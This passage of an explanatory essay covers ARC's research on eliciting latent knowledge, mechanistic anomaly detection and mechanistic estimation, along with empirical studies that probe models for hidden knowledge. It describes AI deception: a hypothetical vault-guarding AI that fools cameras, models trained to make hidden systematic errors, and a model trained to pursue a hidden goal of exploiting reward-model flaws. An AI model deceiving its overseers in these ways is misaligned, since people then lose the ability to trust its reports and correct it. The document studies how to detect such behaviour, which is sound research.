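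The plan also requires that the arguments exist. ARC assumes that every surprising fact about a calculation has an explanation. It calls this assumption the *no-coincidence principle*, after a phrase of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gave the example of simulated billiard balls that keep gathering at one side of the table. People might not expect this, but they would look for a cause and eventually find one. He argued that people have found such explanations in essentially every case in mathematics and physics. Machine learning is the exception so far. Anyone can test how many random maths problems GPT-5.6 gets right, but nobody can predict the number by analysing how the model works.

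### Noticing an unusual reason

ARC first planned to use such explanations for *mechanistic anomaly detection*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied this method to the SmartVault, the imaginary building where an AI guards a diamond and may fool the cameras. Developers would collect many cases in which the camera shows the diamond and they are sure it is there. An algorithm would find an explanation of why the camera keeps showing the diamond, and that explanation would involve the diamond staying put. When the model later predicts another picture showing the diamond, the algorithm would check whether the same explanation covers it. If the picture depends on a fake screen, the explanation shouldn't fit, and the algorithm would raise an alarm.

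An anomaly detector would only have to identify whether something had happened for an unusual reason, so nobody would have to translate the model's concepts into human ones. The 2021 reporter had to answer questions in words, so it could learn to give the answers a person would believe. When Xu discussed anomaly detection with Filan in July 2023, its appeal was that it might catch bad behaviour without anyone knowing in advance what the behaviour would look like.

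ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a small example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern that travels across it. Someone who knew only the rules and some sensor readings might find that certain readings tend to occur together. Gliders passing the sensors would cause this correlation, so looking for its cause is a way to find gliders without already having a word for them.

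But harmless events can have unusual reasons too. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in training, and the AI shoots them down. The diamond is still in the vault, but the old explanation doesn't include robots. ARC had a possible way to tell this from tampering, which was to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether two cameras still agree. If the AI was fooling both cameras, one may now show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it was honestly defending the diamond, the diamond may be lost, but both cameras will show the same thing. The test fails if the robber is also tampering with the cameras, because half a defence would protect only one of them. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no answer to it.

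### Beating random samples

In 2025 ARC chose a goal that is easier to check. Developers usually find out how a network behaves by running it on a random sample of inputs. ARC set out to match or beat this method with a *mechanistic estimator*, which works from the network's weights and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could matter for safety. Suppose a model causes a disaster only if three things happen together, each with a chance of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, an estimator can multiply the three chances and get one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Measuring the three chances separately takes about three million runs in total, while waiting for a disaster to appear in a sample would take about 10<sup>18</sup>.

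The goal rests on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. If somebody runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the network's output divided by N. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that takes no longer than those N runs, up to a constant factor, and does at least as well:

squared error ≤ variance of the output ÷ N

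The estimator may use an explanation of the network, as long as it isn't much longer than the network. People don't have to be able to understand the explanation. In the obvious version of the principle, the explanation could just state the answer instead of explaining the network. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A quick analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The discrepancy might arise because only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Given the explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator would check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

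ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which Mike Winer wrote from his own point of view, uses an example from number theory. The Liouville function, λ, is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number of them. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) is −1. The problem is to find the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, a little over a billion. Suppose somebody calculates λ for 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and the values add up to 40.

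| Method | Calculation | Estimate of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Mechanistic estimator | 40 ÷ 1,073,741,824 | about 0.00000004 |

Both methods use the same 1,000 values. Sampling assumes that the other billion or so have the same average. The mechanistic estimator has no basis for inferring one value from another, so it counts only those 1,000 and uses zero for every unchecked value.

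Here the second guess is much better. A thousand coin flips, scored +1 and −1, typically add up to about 32 above or below zero, so a total of 40 is ordinary luck, but the sampling estimate counts it as a real tendency. If λ behaves like a coin over the whole range, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero. But if λ had a hidden bias, the estimator behind the second guess would miss it completely until somebody pointed it out. ARC is betting that any such bias has an explanation somebody could supply.

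Winer wrote in June 2026 that mathematicians had proved one of the estimator's two assumptions, that λ averages out to zero. They had not proved the other, that the values of λ are independent, but he said it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof checkers.

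This settles part of what Winer called unproven. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than the square root of N, as a sum of N coin flips does. So for large enough ranges, an estimate near zero is now provably good. Independence is a stronger property. For example, it would require neighbouring values of λ to be uncorrelated, which is known as Chowla's conjecture and is not known to follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Winer therefore claimed slightly too much in the footnote, but the example needs only the bound on the sum.

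### A network with random weights

ARC's main success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights on random inputs, without running the networks.

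The inputs follow a bell curve, so the estimator starts with an exact description of them. It then estimates how the first layer's values are distributed, uses that to describe the second layer, and continues to the output. It describes each layer by its *cumulants*. The first are the averages, the second are the variances and correlations, and the higher ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

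Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that this method needs less computation than sampling when the number of layers is fixed, the required accuracy is high enough and the units are suitably smooth. The factor by which it reduces computation grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best versions outperformed sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. Some matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

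The results for rare events matter more for safety. If an event happens once in 100,000 runs, someone who does 1,000 runs will almost certainly not see it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reported that the method could sometimes estimate, to within 30%, a probability this far below what sampling could detect with about the same amount of computation. ARC also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. The estimator also often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't optimized it for real hardware.

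ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar results for a few mathematical problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. ARC has also started a public contest to improve the method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

The method relies on the weights being random, but training creates the kind of higher-order patterns that the estimator drops. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the estimator each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

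ARC had also hoped that mechanistic estimators could always do strictly better than sampling. With N samples, sampling's squared error shrinks like 1/N, so its total over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator would always reduce its error fast enough to keep its total finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true in several cases but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in a direct collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, remains a conjecture.

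### What is still missing

If everything worked, developers would watch a model's training and record each new piece of structure as it appeared. They would use the record to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer acknowledged that much of this doesn't exist.

ARC doesn't know how to describe the structure that training creates. Winer wrote that ARC didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks that nobody had managed to interpret, even though they had fewer than 1,500 parameters.

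ARC also has to work from the training process, because a finished network may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying them after training would reveal only how the network behaves.

ARC has also spent little time on real data. Its methods work on inputs with a known mathematical distribution, but the text people type into a chatbot has no such distribution. Winer thought this problem had recently become a set of manageable technical questions. He said the most neglected part of the agenda was choosing what to align a model to.

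Mechanistic anomaly detection is in the worst state. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and Winer wrote that he couldn't even begin to say how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside and lists it as optional, though it was the part meant to tell a safe diamond from a hacked camera. ARC's recent progress is on tools that might one day help with ELK, but the question from 2021 is about as far from being solved as it was then.

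### Barack, Obama and the queen

Matolcsi had become very sceptical of ARC's agenda by the time he left, though he thought it might still produce something useful. ARC supported him in writing up his objections. He found the no-coincidence principle dubious, but he was more worried about facts that have no explanation inside the network.

GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network, so any explanation of the network has to accept as a brute fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in the training data. But an explanation could then accept "the model behaves nicely when people ask it to" in the same way, which would hide the deception ARC wants to find. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may leave unexplained.

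He also didn't see how an algorithm would decide when to stop explaining. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looks for deeper explanations might spend its whole budget working out gravity and never explain why the model is polite. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the model, such as web pages or the people it talks to, so an explanation might have to include a step like "the shop has competent staff, so there will be food on the shelves". But an equally short explanation, "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond", fits both an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that steals it.

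One ARC researcher replied that a general theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be valuable even if these applications failed. After some discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic use of such a theory in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts.

Another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts. Now it aims to explain everything that a network computes and to accept brute facts only about the outside data. For example, an estimator should predict how much less often a chess program beats a known opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a batch of games would. ARC would still accept "Obama follows Barack" as a brute fact because it is simple, but not "This model always behaves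 nicely", which is about as complicated as the model. Matolcsi thanked the researcher for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

The answer draws the line Matolcsi asked for, at least for a program that runs entirely inside a computer, but it does so by making ARC's task larger. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now wants a single explanation of roughly the same size that covers everything the network has learned. Nobody can yet produce such an explanation for some networks hundreds of millions of times smaller. A reader of Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* had earlier objected that ARC's case for building so much on heuristic arguments was mostly a set of loose associations. The results on random networks partly answer this objection, but a real test requires a trained network.

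In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary, lower than the 50% he gave a worst-case solution to ELK in 2021. He thought good explanations very probably exist, but he put the chance below 50% that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimated that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a good chance it would find out within 6 to 12 months.

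### Trying it on real models

Other researchers have tried to read knowledge out of existing neural networks. The best-known attempt is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. Burns later led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses no human answers at all, so it can't learn the mistakes in them. The researchers take a question, such as whether a cat is a mammal, and show the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They record the model's internal activity each time, then train a simple probe to turn each recording into a probability. The loss has two parts:

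loss = ( p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) )² + ( the smaller of p(yes) and p(no) )²

The first part of the loss pushes the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01, and if it gives 0.5 both times, the loss is 0.25. The probe sorts statements into two groups without identifying which is the true one, but somebody can work that out afterwards.

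Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

But many things besides truth are consistent in this way. A person who believes a statement also disbelieves its opposite. So a human simulator, a reporter that outputs what a person would believe, can score as well on this loss as a direct translator, which outputs what the model itself has inferred. Burns suggested in an accompanying essay that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, and that people could find them all and choose among them.

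Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the worry in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search can be just as low for arbitrary features unrelated to knowledge. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, probes often learned to detect the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes learned to detect her opinion. These probes were simple human simulators, and the loss did not favor the truth over Alice's opinion.

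In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained models to answer correctly in most circumstances but make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes on questions without Bob and tested them on questions with Bob. On a measure of how well a method separates true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's honest and dishonest answers, and 75% when the questions were also harder than any it had trained on. A separate anomaly detector gave a randomly chosen false answer a higher anomaly score than a true one about 95% of the time.

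In these models, a simple probe usually recovered the model's knowledge rather than what Bob would say. This result is the most direct evidence that a direct translator can be easy to learn. But the researchers had invented Bob's mistakes and knew all the right answers. They had also added the errors to models that already had the correct knowledge, which may have changed the models only superficially. The probe's success with Bob is weak evidence about ARC's hard case, in which a model has concepts people don't share and answers questions nobody can check.

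Anthropic ran a different kind of test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever reward models wrongly score highly, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. This shows that access to a model's weights and training data helps people discover a hidden goal, but it doesn't distinguish between the two reporters, because the teams were looking for clues to something a person could recognize and confirm once it was found.

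Researchers have since built something close to ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues, describes language models trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. These oracles could recover facts and bad tendencies that further training had put into a model, even when nothing in the text revealed them and the oracles had never trained on such a model. On three of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method.

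An oracle that reports something absent from the text can't just be guessing what a reader of the text would think, so in those cases it behaves like a direct translator. But the researchers knew what they had hidden, and they trained the oracles on questions with known answers. ARC's 2021 argument therefore still applies, and the scores don't show whether an oracle would still behave like a direct translator when the people asking don't know the answer.

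ELK remains unsolved, both as ARC posed it and in practice for models that know much more than people do. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope was for AI systems to work out the answer themselves. But Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like this, which people can't supervise well, because flawed human judgment lets their errors through.
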